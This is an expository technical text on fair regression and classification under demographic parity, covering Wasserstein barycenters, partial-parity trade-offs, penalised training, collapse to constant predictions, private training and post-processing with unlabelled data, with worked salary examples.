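Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term levelling down for this kind of result, in which a method reaches equality by making the better-off group worse off. They object mainly to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged group, so by their test the choice of weights matters a great deal. In the company with 20% of its staff in group 1, proportional weights give group 1 everything that group 2 loses. With equal weights, only a quarter of the loss reaches group 1, because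 one employee gains 7.5 thousand on average for every four who lose 7.5 thousand each, and the company keeps the rest. With inverse weights, about 6% of the loss reaches group 1.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would rather level up, by setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as the share of patients with cancer whom a screening programme must detect. In the salary example, moving group 1 onto group 2's distribution and leaving group 2 unchanged levels up and still gives exact parity. By an identity in Wang and colleagues, the risk of a rank-preserving adjustment for two groups is the squared change in the weighted average of the two quantile functions, plus w₁w₂ times the squared change in the gap between them, with both averaged over ranks. Parity closes the gap whatever the common distribution, so the second term is always U(f*). Raising the weighted average adds to the risk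 through the first term.

With proportional weights, levelling up has a risk of 46.7 instead of 37.3, and it adds 3 thousand per employee, or about 7%, to the payroll. With equal weights, it doubles the risk from 58.3 to 116.7. The exactly fair optimum cuts group 2's pay because squared error penalizes a cut and a rise of the same size equally.

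## Deciding how much disparity to allow

Exact parity changes the typical salary in the running example by about 7.6 thousand. A company that wants a smaller gap with less upheaval needs a rule between f* and f0*. Chzhen and Schreuder choose a number α between 0 and 1 and look for the predictor with the least risk among those that satisfy

U(f) ≤ α · U(f*).

They call this constraint α-relative improvement. Setting α = 0 requires exact parity, α = 1 requires nothing, and α = 1/4 lets a predictor keep a quarter of the unfairness of f*. For every α, the best predictor is a weighted average of f* and f0*:

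f_α*(x, s) = √α · f*(x, s) + (1 − √α) · f0*(x, s)

At α = 1/4, both weights are 1/2, so a member of group 1 with a market salary of 35 thousand and an exactly fair salary of 43.75 thousand gets about 39.4 thousand. Once f* and f0* are known, changing α requires no new optimisation.

### Part of the way to the barycenter

The formula comes from a geometric lemma that holds in any metric space where barycenters exist. Let a_1, …, a_K be points with weights w_s and barycenter C_a. Suppose the points must move to new positions b_1, …, b_K so that the weighted sum of squared distances to their own barycenter is at most α times the original sum. The weighted sum of squared distances that the points move is smallest when each one goes a fraction 1 − √α of the way along the shortest path to C_a.

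To prove this, let D(a, b) = √(Σ_s w_s · d²(a_s, b_s)) be the distance between the old and new positions. Let V(a) = D(a, C_a) be the spread of the points around their barycenter, where D(a, C) means that every a_s is compared with the same point C. The constraint on the new positions is then V(b) ≤ √α · V(a). The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which D inherits from d:

V(a) ≤ D(a, C_b) ≤ D(a, b) + D(b, C_b) = D(a, b) + V(b) ≤ D(a, b) + √α · V(a).

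The first step holds because C_a is the centre that minimises the total, so using C_b instead can't reduce it. The second applies the triangle inequality to the path from each a_s to C_b through b_s, and the last applies the constraint. Rearranging gives D(a, b) ≥ (1 − √α) · V(a) for every permitted move.

Moving each point a fraction 1 − √α of the way to C_a attains exactly this value. A fraction √α of each point's path remains, so D(b, C_a) = √α · V(a). The spread V(b) is measured from the best possible centre, so it is at most √α · V(a) and the constraint holds.

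For predictions, the points are the groups' distributions of f*, the distance is W2, and V(a)² is U(f*). As in the proof for exact parity, pairing each person's f* with their f gives a transport plan, so the risk of f is at least D². Any predictor that meets the constraint therefore has risk at least (1 − √α)² · U(f*). A predictor reaches this bound by moving each group's distribution part of the way along the shortest path to the barycenter. On the number line, this path moves each person at constant speed from f*(x, s) to f0*(x, s), and stopping everyone after a fraction 1 − √α of the way gives the formula for f_α*. As with exact parity, this step requires f* to have no ties.

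### What partial parity costs

The difference between f_α* and f* is (1 − √α) times the difference between f0* and f*. Squaring and averaging this gives the risk, and the lemma gives the unfairness:

R(f_α*) = (1 − √α)² · U(f*)  and  U(f_α*) = α · U(f*).

In the salary example with equal weights, U(f*) is 58.3. The last two columns of the table show the gap between the groups' median salaries, in thousands, and the largest difference between the groups in the share that passes any one cut-off.

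| α | Weight on f* | Risk | Unfairness | Gap at the median | Gap at the worst cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 58.3 | 15 | 67 points |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 10.6 | 50 points |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 36 points |
| 0 | 0 | 58.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the unfairness U adds only about 8.6% of the risk that exact parity would add. But U is an average of squared gaps, so the gaps themselves shrink only by the factor √α. Halving U narrows the median gap by 29%, from 15 to 10.6 thousand. To halve the gap, the company has to set α = 1/4, which adds 25% of the risk that exact parity would add.

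Taking square roots makes the trade-off a straight line:

√R(f_α*) + √U(f_α*) = √U(f*).

The right-hand side is 7.6 thousand in the example. Each thousand taken off the root of the unfairness always adds a thousand to the typical change in a salary, so the steep first gains come from squaring. Chzhen and Schreuder extend the lemma to other powers. If both risk and unfairness are measured by average absolute distance, the same argument gives an increase in risk of (1 − α) times the increase needed for exact parity, so halving the disparity adds half as much risk as removing it.

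*Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) squares the risk but not the unfairness, which it measures with W1. With two groups, a predictor that gives weight ε to f* and 1 − ε to f0* keeps a share ε of this unfairness and incurs (1 − ε)² of the increase in risk that exact parity would cause. Halving the unfairness therefore incurs 25% of that increase. The paper's predictors are the same as those above, with ε = √α. A company can truthfully describe the same salary rule as keeping half the disparity or a quarter of it, so reports should state the measure along with the level.

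Experiments by Wang and colleagues show roughly how well the formula holds for fitted models. In a simulation with two groups, halving the W2 gap caused about a quarter of the increase in squared error that exact parity caused, as predicted. On income records from California, with White and non-White adults as the groups, exact parity lowered R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains) by 0.0078, from 0.5817. By the formula, keeping 48% of the gap should have recovered about 73% of this loss, but it recovered 61%. Part of the shortfall arose because their procedure rebuilds every prediction from estimated ranks, which slightly lowers accuracy even without a parity constraint. R² rose by 0.0008 at the last step of the path, where they switched the rebuilding off. The results also come from a single split of the data.

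### The Pareto frontier

A predictor is Pareto efficient if no other predictor is better on risk or unfairness without being worse on the other. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the Pareto frontier, the set of all such predictors, consists of exactly the predictors f_α* for α from 0 to 1.

The first steps of the triangle argument, which do not use the constraint, already show this. For any predictor f at all,

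√R(f) + √U(f) ≥ √U(f*),

and the f_α* are the predictors for which the two sides are equal. If f is less unfair than f* but lies above this line, then the f_α* with the same unfairness has a lower risk. If f is at least as unfair as f* and differs from it, then f* is better, because it has no risk.

Equalising the groups' averages is inefficient. In the salary example, shifting each group by 7.5 thousand has a risk of 56.25 and leaves an unfairness of 2.1, while the f_α* with the same unfairness (α ≈ 0.036) has a risk of 38.4. Most of the extra risk arises because the shift closes the average gap completely but overshoots at low ranks and undershoots at high ones.

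Drawing the frontier requires only the number U(f*), so a company can see every available combination of risk and unfairness before it builds any fair model.

### A penalty instead of a limit

Many methods add a penalty for unfairness to the training objective instead of setting a limit. The population version is to minimise

R(f) + λ · U(f)

over all predictors f, where λ ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. The minimiser must be Pareto efficient when λ is positive, so it is one of the f_α*, and it remains to find α. Writing v for √α and dividing by U(f*), the objective becomes (1 − v)² + λv². Its derivative, −2(1 − v) + 2λv, is zero at v = 1/(1 + λ). So

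α = (1 + λ)^(−2)  and  f_α* = (f* + λ · f0*) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0 the result is f*. With λ = 1 it is the midpoint between f* and f0*, which has α = 1/4. Halving the unfairness takes λ = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. No finite penalty produces exact parity. For example, λ = 9 still leaves 1% of the unfairness, with the gap at every rank a tenth of its original size. Closing the remaining gap raises the excess risk from 81% to 100% of its value at exact parity, so a company that can tolerate a gap of this size avoids 19% of that excess risk.

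The relation between λ and α is the same for every dataset and every unit of money, because rescaling the predictions multiplies R and U by the same factor. But it depends on using U as the penalty. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the squared W2 distance between two groups. This distance equals U divided by the product of the group weights, so a penalty weight of 1 there corresponds to λ = 4 and α = 0.04 when the groups are the same size. If one group makes up 1% of the population, the same weight corresponds to λ ≈ 101 and α ≈ 0.0001. Copying a penalty weight from another project can therefore enforce a very different level of parity.

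### When the formulas hold

The results assume that error is squared, that the predictor can be any function of the features and the group, that the group is known at prediction time, and that f* has no ties. They also describe the best predictors when f* is known, so having to estimate f* adds further error.

If the model must come from a restricted class, such as linear functions, f_α* may not belong to it, and the one-to-one match between λ and α can fail. If a person's group is unknown, their rank within it can't be computed. The trade-off also depends on how accuracy is measured. Hu and colleagues used US census data to predict who has public health coverage and measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. F1 was 0.538 without a correction, 0.528 with half the disparity and 0.516 at exact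 parity. Halving the disparity therefore produced about 45% of the loss at parity, compared with 25% under the formula for squared error.

The lemma also applies beyond demographic parity. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses it for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The paper compares the groups separately at each value of an additional variable, combines the Wasserstein distances into one averaged distance, and obtains the same formulas for risk and unfairness.

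### Choosing α

The frontier rules out wasteful predictors but does not determine which point on it to choose. Chzhen and Schreuder argue that α is easier to interpret than a limit on the KS or total variation distance, because it states what share of the existing disparity remains. But that share can still be a large amount if the existing disparity is large. Suppose a second company has the same pattern of salaries as the first, with gaps a tenth as wide. At α = 1/4, the median gap is 7.5 thousand in the first company and 0.75 thousand in the second. A company that refits its model each year under a fixed α would also allow a wider gap whenever the market became more unequal.

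Wang and colleagues avoid this by setting the limit in the units of the prediction. For two groups, capping W2 gives the same predictors f_α*, where √α is the cap divided by the original distance. In the first company, where the distance is 15.3 thousand, a cap of 5 thousand corresponds to α ≈ 0.11 and the risk is 26.4. In the second company the distance is already 1.5 thousand, so the cap changes nothing. An absolute cap makes sense if a given gap in pay does the same harm wherever it occurs. A relative level is more useful for setting improvement targets, or when the unit means little, as with a credit score.

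With three or more groups, the two approaches produce different predictors. One of the simulations by Wang and colleagues has three groups whose predictions differ only by a shift, with averages 1, 3 and 5 and population shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. Suppose the aim is to halve the largest gap, from 4 to 2. Setting α = 1/4 halves every gap, so the two smaller gaps also narrow, from 2 to 1. Capping the gap between each pair at 2 leaves the middle group unchanged, raises the lowest by 1.43 and lowers the highest by 0.57. The cap gives a slightly lower risk, 0.57 instead of 0.61, but a higher U, 0.73 instead of 0.61.

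U can also be small when the gap between two small groups is large, because it counts each pair in proportion to the product of the groups' weights. In an analysis of White, Black and Asian adults in the California data, about three quarters of the sample was White, but the widest gap at every tolerance was between Black and Asian adults. The predictor f_α* shrinks all gaps by the same factor, including this one, but another predictor could satisfy the same limit on U by reducing mainly the gaps with White adults. Anyone who checks a model against α should therefore also look at the distance between each pair of groups.

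Partial parity can also avoid some results that people may find hard to accept. Exact parity puts the member of group 1 on 35 thousand above the member of group 2 on 45 thousand. At α = 1/4 they get 39.4 and 41.25 thousand, so they stay in their original order. Their order reverses when α falls below about 0.15. If the market underpays group 1, though, avoiding the reversal leaves part of the underpayment in place.

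A company can also lower α over several years, as Hu and colleagues suggest, to avoid abrupt changes. The weight on f* is √α, so setting α to 9/16, 1/4, 1/16 and 0 over four years lowers that weight from 1 to 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. Each person's salary then changes by the same amount every year. Lowering α in equal steps, to 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, would leave half of the total change to the last year. If each group is weighted by its population share, the payroll stays constant throughout.

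The barycenter at the end of this path may have an unfamiliar shape that is hard to justify. Hu and colleagues let the user choose a family of distributions, such as normal distributions for university grades, and replace f0* with a fair predictor whose distribution is the member of that family closest to the barycenter. This predictor is easier to explain but usually has a higher risk. It can also reduce disparities within the groups. In the health-coverage data, they corrected predictions for disparity between people earning less than $45,000 and everyone else, then measured the disparity for those earning less than $15,000, whom the method could not identify. This disparity was 0.328 without a correction, 0.213 with the barycenter and 0.120 with a beta distribution. F1 at exact parity was almost the same for the two corrections. The theory does not guarantee an improvement for such hidden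 groups, so the result depends on how well the chosen shape suits them.

The choice of α also depends on the measure of disparity. Generali Lince and colleagues compare a penalty on squared W2 with one on total variation. With squared W2, every prediction moves the same fraction of the way towards its fair value. With total variation, the method pairs people from the two groups and either gives both the same prediction, if the change required is small enough, or leaves both predictions unchanged. They associate the first with egalitarianism, the view that inequality is a burden to reduce across the whole population, and the second with sufficientarianism, the view that as many people as possible should have equality, even if some remain far apart. A company mainly worried about the widest pay gaps has reason to be wary of total variation, because it leaves those gaps untouched.

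## Training a model with a Wasserstein penalty

The formulas for f0* and f_α* allow the predictor to be any function, but a model builder usually fits one kind of model to a finite dataset. In-processing adds the Wasserstein penalty to that model's training objective.

### Logistic regression with a W1 penalty

Jiang and colleagues did this for yes/no outcomes. A logistic regression with parameters θ gives each person a score p between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of a yes. The training objective multiplies the usual logistic loss by a coefficient a and the W1 penalty by (1 − a)b. Dividing by a leaves one penalty weight:

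L(θ) + λ · Σ_s W1(ν_s, ν̄),  with λ = (1 − a)b/a.

Here L is the average logistic loss, ν_s is the distribution of scores in group s, and ν̄ is the barycenter of these distributions for W1. Jiang and colleagues tried a = 0.5, which makes λ equal to b, with b between 0.01 and 100. They also tried a = 0, which drops the accuracy term.

The sum weights all groups equally, while the barycenter weights them by size. For W1, the barycenter's value at each rank is the weighted median of the groups' values at that rank, not their weighted average. With two groups of unequal size, the W1 barycenter is therefore the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's distribution has to change.

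### The gradient

Gradient descent needs to know how W1 responds to a small change in θ. Let q_j be the values that represent the barycenter and T_ij the mass that the best transport plan sends from score p_i to q_j. Then

W1 = Σ_ij T_ij · |p_i − q_j|.

The transport plan T can be found by sorting the scores and the barycenter values, then matching their mass in order. Suppose a group has two scores, 0.2 and 0.6, each with mass 1/2, and the barycenter has three values, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each with mass 1/3. Of the mass at 0.2, 1/3 moves to 0.3 and the remaining 1/6 to 0.4. Of the mass at 0.6, 1/6 moves to 0.4 and 1/3 to 0.5. The total cost is W1 ≈ 0.133. Four of the six entries of T are non-zero. With N scores and M barycenter values, at most N + M − 1 entries are non-zero, so the work after sorting grows linearly in N + M.

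A small enough change in the scores leaves their order alone, so T stays the same and only the distances change. If the score 0.2 rises by a tiny amount h, it gets closer to both of its destinations and W1 falls by h/2. In a logistic regression, p_i changes with θ at the rate p_i(1 − p_i)x_i, where x_i is the person's feature vector. Putting the two together,

∇W1 = Σ_ij T_ij · sign(p_i − q_j) · p_i(1 − p_i) · x_i.

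The gradient of the W1 penalty depends on p_i − q_j only through its sign, so the penalty pulls a score that is 0.01 from its destination as hard as one that is 0.3 away. With squared W2, the factor sign(p_i − q_j) becomes 2(p_i − q_j), and the pull weakens as the groups get closer.

### Running it

Jiang and colleagues started from an ordinary fitted logistic regression. They approximated the barycenter on a grid of 50 or 90 bins and drew samples from it. Their algorithm can recompute the barycenter at a set interval, but they set that interval above the maximum of 80,000 steps, so they computed it only once, at the start. The groups' score distributions therefore move towards a fixed compromise between their distributions under the unconstrained model.

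At about 0.02 seconds per step, a full run of 80,000 steps takes about 27 minutes. A single run is quick, but the sweep covered 72 combinations of a, b and step size, each with several settings for the barycenter.

Training starts from the unconstrained model, so disparity usually falls and error usually rises with more steps, and one can stop when the balance is acceptable. With early stopping, the number of steps also controls disparity, so a reported λ alone doesn't determine how much disparity remains, and the formula that links λ to α in the ideal case no longer applies.

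Jiang and colleagues also prove a generalization lemma, which bounds the disparity in the population by the disparity in the sample. Let n be the size of the smallest group, or of the barycenter sample if that is smaller. For K groups and scores between 0 and 1, if

n ≥ 16K² · log(2K/δ)/ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the weighted sum of W1 distances in the population exceeds its value in the sample by at most ε. For two groups, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 28,000 people in the smaller group. For four groups it requires about 130,000 in each, while the largest dataset in their tests has 48,842 people in total. The proof also treats the model as fixed before the sample is drawn. Training chooses θ to make the sample's disparity small, so the training sample can look fairer than the lemma allows for. It is safer to measure disparity on fresh data.

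### Tests on four datasets

The Adult data record whether a US adult earns more than $50,000, with four groups defined by race and gender. The German Credit data cover 1,000 loan applicants labeled as good or bad risks, with two age groups. The Bank Marketing data record whether a client subscribed to a term deposit, with five age groups. The task in Communities and Crime is to predict whether a community has a high crime rate, with eight groups based on racial composition.

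The table gives the error at a cut-off of 0.5 and the sum of the W1 distances between all pairs of groups. The last column in each block shows results for a post-processing method from the same paper, which moves the unconstrained model's scores to the barycenter.

| Dataset | Error: no constraint | Error: W1 penalty | Error: post-processing | Disparity: no constraint | Disparity: W1 penalty | Disparity: post-processing |
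|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | .142 | .199 | .174 | .806 | .044 | .042 |
| German Credit | .248 | .306 | .258 | .103 | .003 | .023 |
| Bank Marketing | .094 | .114 | .100 | .61 | .050 | .062 |
| Crime | .116 | .313 | .321 | 7.649 | .039 | .680 |

The sums are hard to compare across datasets because the number of pairs differs. The average distance per pair fell from .134 to .007 on Adult, which has six pairs, and from .273 to .001 on Crime, which has 28.

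On Adult, post-processing beat the penalty on both measures, though the penalty had slightly lower error averaged over 100 cut-offs (.208 against .214). Jiang and colleagues also tested a method that shifts each group's scores to equalise acceptance rates only at a cut-off of 0.5. This method raised the summed disparity on Adult from .806 to 1.058 because it increased disparity at other cut-offs.

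### Collapse to a constant decision

A classifier that gives everybody the more common label has equal acceptance rates in all groups, and its error is the share of the other label. Several of the penalised results look like this.

In the Crime data, the positive label means a crime rate above the 70th percentile, so about 30% of communities have it. The penalised model's error there was .313. On German Credit its error was .306. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, report a default rate of 30.0% in South German Credit, a corrected version of the same 1,000 applications. On Bank Marketing the error was .114, but Jiang and colleagues do not give the share of subscribers to compare it with.

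Other columns of Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that the model gave nearly everyone the majority label, although they do not discuss this. On German Credit and Crime, the acceptance-rate gap at 0.5 was zero to three decimals. The Crime test set has 499 communities in eight groups, and all eight are very unlikely to have the same acceptance rate unless it is 0 or 1. The error averaged over all cut-offs was .311 and .315, almost the same as at 0.5, which suggests that nearly every score was close to one end of the scale.

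In Adult, by contrast, about 24% of people are high earners, according to *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization* (Risser, Vincenot and Loubes, 2019), so classifying everyone as a low earner would give an error of about .24. The penalised model had an error of .199, which means it still distinguished between people. The variant that ignores the group at prediction time had an error of .230, much closer to that of the constant decision.

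The selection rule probably contributed, because Jiang and colleagues picked the settings with the lowest summed disparity from a sweep that included runs with no accuracy term. The fixed barycenter should discourage bunching, since bunched scores are far from a spread-out target. But a large step can push scores close to 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is nearly zero and the penalty's gradient vanishes. Without an accuracy term, there is no other gradient to move them back.

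Jiang and colleagues recommend averaging the error over cut-offs as a robust measure, but this average does not reveal the problem. On German Credit, the unconstrained model had an average error of .319. A model that puts every applicant at the majority end of the scale would score about .306 and look like an improvement.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues offer a clearer case. They trained three kinds of model on eight credit datasets, comparing borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. Their penalty sums the W1 distances between the age groups among defaulters and among non-defaulters, so it targets equalized odds, not parity. On 233,154 vehicle loans, a neural network had an AUC of .638 without a penalty. (AUC is the chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter, so .5 means no ability to rank.) With the penalty at λ = 0.1, the AUC was .500 in all ten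 runs. The mean squared error of the network's probabilities was .170, the same as predicting the 21.7% default rate for every loan (0.217 · 0.783 = 0.170).

At the same λ, logistic regression kept an AUC of .595, and a hybrid of a linear model and a neural network kept .611. All three models could have predicted a constant, but only the neural network did, so it probably got stuck and did not find the true minimum of its objective. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a penalty method whose predictions bunched in the middle of the scale. In that comparison, methods that treat fairness as a constraint and adjust its multiplier during training kept their predictions closest to the unconstrained distribution.

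### When the model class is too small

A penalised model can miss the Pareto frontier because of poor optimisation, or because the predictors on the frontier are outside its class.

In the salary example, again with equal weights, suppose pay depends on one skill x, with f* = 20 + 10x in group 1 and f* = 30 + 10x in group 2. Skill is uniform between 0 and 2 in group 1 and between 0 and 3 in group 2, which gives the same salary distributions as before, 20 to 40 and 30 to 60 thousand. The company fits a linear model with a separate intercept for each group and one slope m for everybody. This class contains f*. The predictions span a range of 2m in group 1 and 3m in group 2, which are equal only if m = 0, so the only predictors in the class that satisfy parity predict the same salary for everyone.

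Minimising R + λU within this class gives a gap of 15/(1 + λ) between the groups' averages and a slope of 10/(1 + λ/26). As λ increases, the intercepts change quickly and the slope changes slowly.

| λ | Gap in averages | Slope m | Risk | Lowest risk of any predictor with the same unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 49.1 | 40.1 |
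| 100 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 89.3 | 53.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 110.4 | 58.3 |

A mild penalty adds little risk because most of the disparity is between the group averages, which the model can fix with its intercepts. A heavy penalty removes the rest by flattening the predicted salaries within each group. At exact parity, the risk is almost twice that of f0*, and skill no longer affects predicted pay. Giving each group its own slope would avoid this here, since f0* is 25 + 12.5x in group 1 and 25 + 8.3x in group 2.

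With U as the penalty, the slope shrinks but never reaches zero at a finite λ. An unsquared W1 penalty can reduce it to zero. In this example, a penalty of λ · W1 between the two groups produces identical salaries for everyone once λ exceeds about 45.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues approximated a frontier numerically for eight credit datasets, by searching for the set of scores with the lowest expected log loss at each level of disparity. On the two datasets where the relation between features and default was strongly nonlinear, logistic regression stayed further from the frontier than the flexible models at every penalty weight. In one of them, Give Me Some Credit, the unpenalised AUC was .669 for logistic regression and .856 for the neural network. On the other six, the path of logistic regression was generally comparable to those of the flexible models. On South German Credit it reached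 low disparity more directly than they did, perhaps because that dataset is so small.

Flexibility does not remove the tradeoff between parity and predictive performance, either. On the Taiwan credit data, the other strongly nonlinear dataset, raising λ to 2 reduced the hybrid model's disparity from about .08 to nearly zero but increased its excess log loss from about .01 to .10.

### Local minima and exact optimisation

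Even for a linear predictor and squared error, the penalised objective can have several minima, because changing the parameters can change the order of the predictions. Suppose group A has people with features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and group B has people with features (0, 1) and (0, −1). A linear predictor with weights θ₁ and θ₂ predicts ±θ₁ in group A and ±θ₂ in group B, so the W2 distance between the groups' predictions is the difference between |θ₁| and |θ₂|. The weights (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both satisfy parity, but the point halfway between them, (1.5, 0), has a distance of 1.5.

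If f* has weights (2, 1) and the groups count equally, the best fair predictor has weights (1.5, 1.5) and a risk of 0.25. Gradient descent with a heavy penalty, started at a negative θ₂, can settle near (0.5, −0.5) instead. That predictor is also fair, but its risk is 2.25 and it reverses the order of the people in group B. Starting from the unconstrained fit, as Jiang and colleagues did, avoids the bad minimum in this example but is not guaranteed to do so in general.

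In *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024) look for the global optimum of a reversed version of the usual problem. The user sets a limit on lost efficiency, for example a cost at most 5% above the lowest achievable, and the method minimises the largest Wasserstein distance between any two groups within that limit. Ye et al. prove that this problem is strongly NP-hard, even when predictions are linear in the parameters and there is no limit on lost efficiency, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

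Ye and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer convex program, which commercial solvers can handle. The problem is much easier once the order of the predictions is fixed, so the integer variables encode that order. For each person and each k, a variable that is 0 or 1 records whether the person's prediction is among the k lowest in the group. A group of n people therefore needs n² such variables, which is a million for a group of 1,000. Exact solutions are therefore mainly useful for small problems or for checking how far a gradient method falls short. Ye and colleagues also derive a lower bound on W2 that is easier to compute because it uses only averages and standard deviations, but minimising that bound is NP-hard as well.

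### Neural networks and small batches

Neural networks usually train on small batches. The loss on a batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on all the data, but the Wasserstein distance between groups in a batch is a biased estimate of the full-data distance, because two small samples differ by chance even when the groups have identical distributions. Logistic regression trained on all the data at once does not have this problem.

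Suppose predictions are uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, so the predictor is perfectly fair, and a batch contains m people from each group. The expected squared W2 distance between the two samples, computed by matching them by rank, is 1/(3(m + 1)). This is 0.0007 for m = 500, 0.013 for m = 25 and 0.056 for m = 5. A batch of 50 with a 10% minority has about five minority members.

This chance disparity is proportional to the variance of the predictions, so training can reduce it by making all predictions more alike. When f* has these fair, uniform predictions, the loss is squared error and the squared distance has a penalty weight of 1, training that can only rescale the predictions around their average will shrink their spread to 60% of the correct value with m = 5, 87% with m = 25 and 99% with m = 500. A penalty calculated from small batches therefore pushes a model towards constant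 predictions even when there is no unfairness to remove.

Risser and colleagues avoid most of this by estimating both groups' cumulative distribution functions before each batch from all the training records, or from a large random subsample if there are too many. They then calculate the gradient only for the members of the batch. Each member's score moves towards the score at the same rank in the other group, with a push proportional to the distance between them. The drawback is that the network has to score many more records than the batch contains.

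To choose λ, they suggest training for a few epochs without the penalty, comparing the average sizes of the loss and penalty gradients, and setting λ so that the penalty gradient, once multiplied by λ, is between 0.1 and 1 times the size of the loss gradient. They then adjust λ at each epoch. On the Adult dataset, they lowered λ by a tenth if accuracy fell below 75%, and otherwise raised it by a tenth if the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates was below 0.85.

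In that run, the ratio for women and men rose from 0.37 to 0.68, while accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. The network still identified 83% of high earners in one group and 85% in the other, so it had not collapsed into refusing everybody. Error rates within each outcome are a better check for collapse than accuracy, because refusing everybody would still be about 76% accurate.

Risser and colleagues also ran an experiment with handwritten digits in which the unfairness came from the labels. The task was to tell the digits 5 to 9 from 0 to 4. They turned half the images upside down, and in the training data for that group they mislabelled 65% of the sevens. The test labels stayed correct. The penalty raised the acceptance ratio on the test images from 0.86 to 0.96, and the share of high digits that the network recognised in the affected group from 83% to 91%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising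 by a point in one group and falling by a point in the other. Enforcing parity repaired part of the damage, as one would expect if the correctly labelled data satisfy parity.

Photographs of celebrities were harder than the digits. A larger network predicted whether annotators had called a face attractive, and the groups were people labelled young and everyone else. The acceptance ratio reached about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy, but raising it above 0.8, a common threshold in US discrimination practice, greatly reduced accuracy. Once λ exceeded about 0.005, similar settings gave very different results. Some networks were fair but inaccurate, while others were inaccurate and still had a ratio of about 0.3. The useful penalty weights were between 0.0035 and 0.0055, compared with about 0.00002 for the digits.

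### Private training

The same gradients can leak information about the people in the training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise in proportion to the largest change that one person's record could make to the result. For an ordinary loss, that change is easy to bound because each record contributes one term to an average. With a Wasserstein penalty, replacing one record also shifts other people's ranks and therefore the scores they are compared with.

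Rodríguez-Vítores, Lalanne and Loubes (2025), in *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients*, show that the effect is still small. When a rank shifts by one place, the matching score changes only by the gap to its neighbour, and these gaps add up to no more than the whole range of the predictions. For a squared W2 penalty between two groups of sizes n₀ and n₁, one record can change the gradient by at most

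16ML/min(n₀, n₁),

where M caps the size of each prediction and L caps the size of its gradient. The method enforces both caps by clipping. The corresponding bound for the loss is 2C/n, where C is the cap on each record's loss gradient.

The smallest group therefore determines how much noise is needed. With 10,000 records, 500 of them from the minority, and all caps equal to 1, the bound is 0.0002 for the loss and 0.032 for the penalty, or 160 times larger. With two groups of 5,000, the penalty's bound is only 16 times larger than the loss's. For an equalized-odds penalty, the smallest combination of group and outcome determines the noise.

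Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues build each batch by sampling about a fifth of each group, so a small group is never left out by chance. In simulated classification, regression and data-compression tasks, training with a privacy budget of 1, a fairly strict setting, gave results close to those of training without noise, and the penalty still reduced the disparity. They did not test the method on real data. The privacy guarantee treats the group sizes as fixed, so it does not hide how many people belong to each group.

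## Adjusting a trained regressor with unlabelled data

The formula for the exactly fair optimum f0* uses f*, the distribution of f* in each group, and the group weights. Chzhen and colleagues estimate each of these and plug the estimates in. Only the estimate of f* needs outcomes. Unlabelled records are enough for the rest, and they are often easier to collect. An insurer, for instance, has the details of everyone who asks for a quote but learns about claims only from those who buy a policy.

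### The procedure

1. Fit any regression method to the labelled records, and call the result f̂.
2. Take unlabelled records that played no part in the fit. Separate them by group, and split each group's records into a rank half and a quantile half.
3. Calculate f̂ for every unlabelled record and add a tiny random number, the jitter, to each result. Chzhen and colleagues suggest numbers between −0.00001 and 0.00001.
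4. For a new person, calculate f̂ and add jitter. The person's estimated rank is the share of their own group's rank half that lies at or below this value.
5. Look up the value at that rank in every group's quantile half, and average these values, weighting each group by its share of the population.

Suppose a company has six unlabelled applicants from each of two equally large groups, with these predicted salaries in thousands:

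| | Rank half | Quantile half |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 24, 28, 35 | 25, 31, 38 |
| Group 2 | 36, 48, 54 | 37, 46, 55 |

A new applicant from group 1 has a predicted salary of 30. Two of the three values in the group's rank half are lower, so the estimated rank is 2/3. The values at rank 2/3 in the two groups' quantile halves are 31 and 46, and the adjusted salary is their average, 38.5. A new applicant from group 2 with a predicted salary of 45 has an estimated rank of 1/3. The values at that rank are 25 and 37, so the adjusted salary is 31.

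If predictions are uniform between 20 and 40 in group 1 and between 30 and 60 in group 2, as in the earlier salary example, both applicants are at their group's median and should get 37.5. The errors arise because three records are far too few to estimate a rank. With so few records, the map can also produce only the salaries 31, 38.5 and 46.5.

The method is still fast with thousands of records, because the company sorts each half once and then needs only a quick search for each new person. The sorted lists contain individual people's predictions, which may be sensitive. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) develops a version of the method that protects these predictions.

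### What the jitter and the split are for

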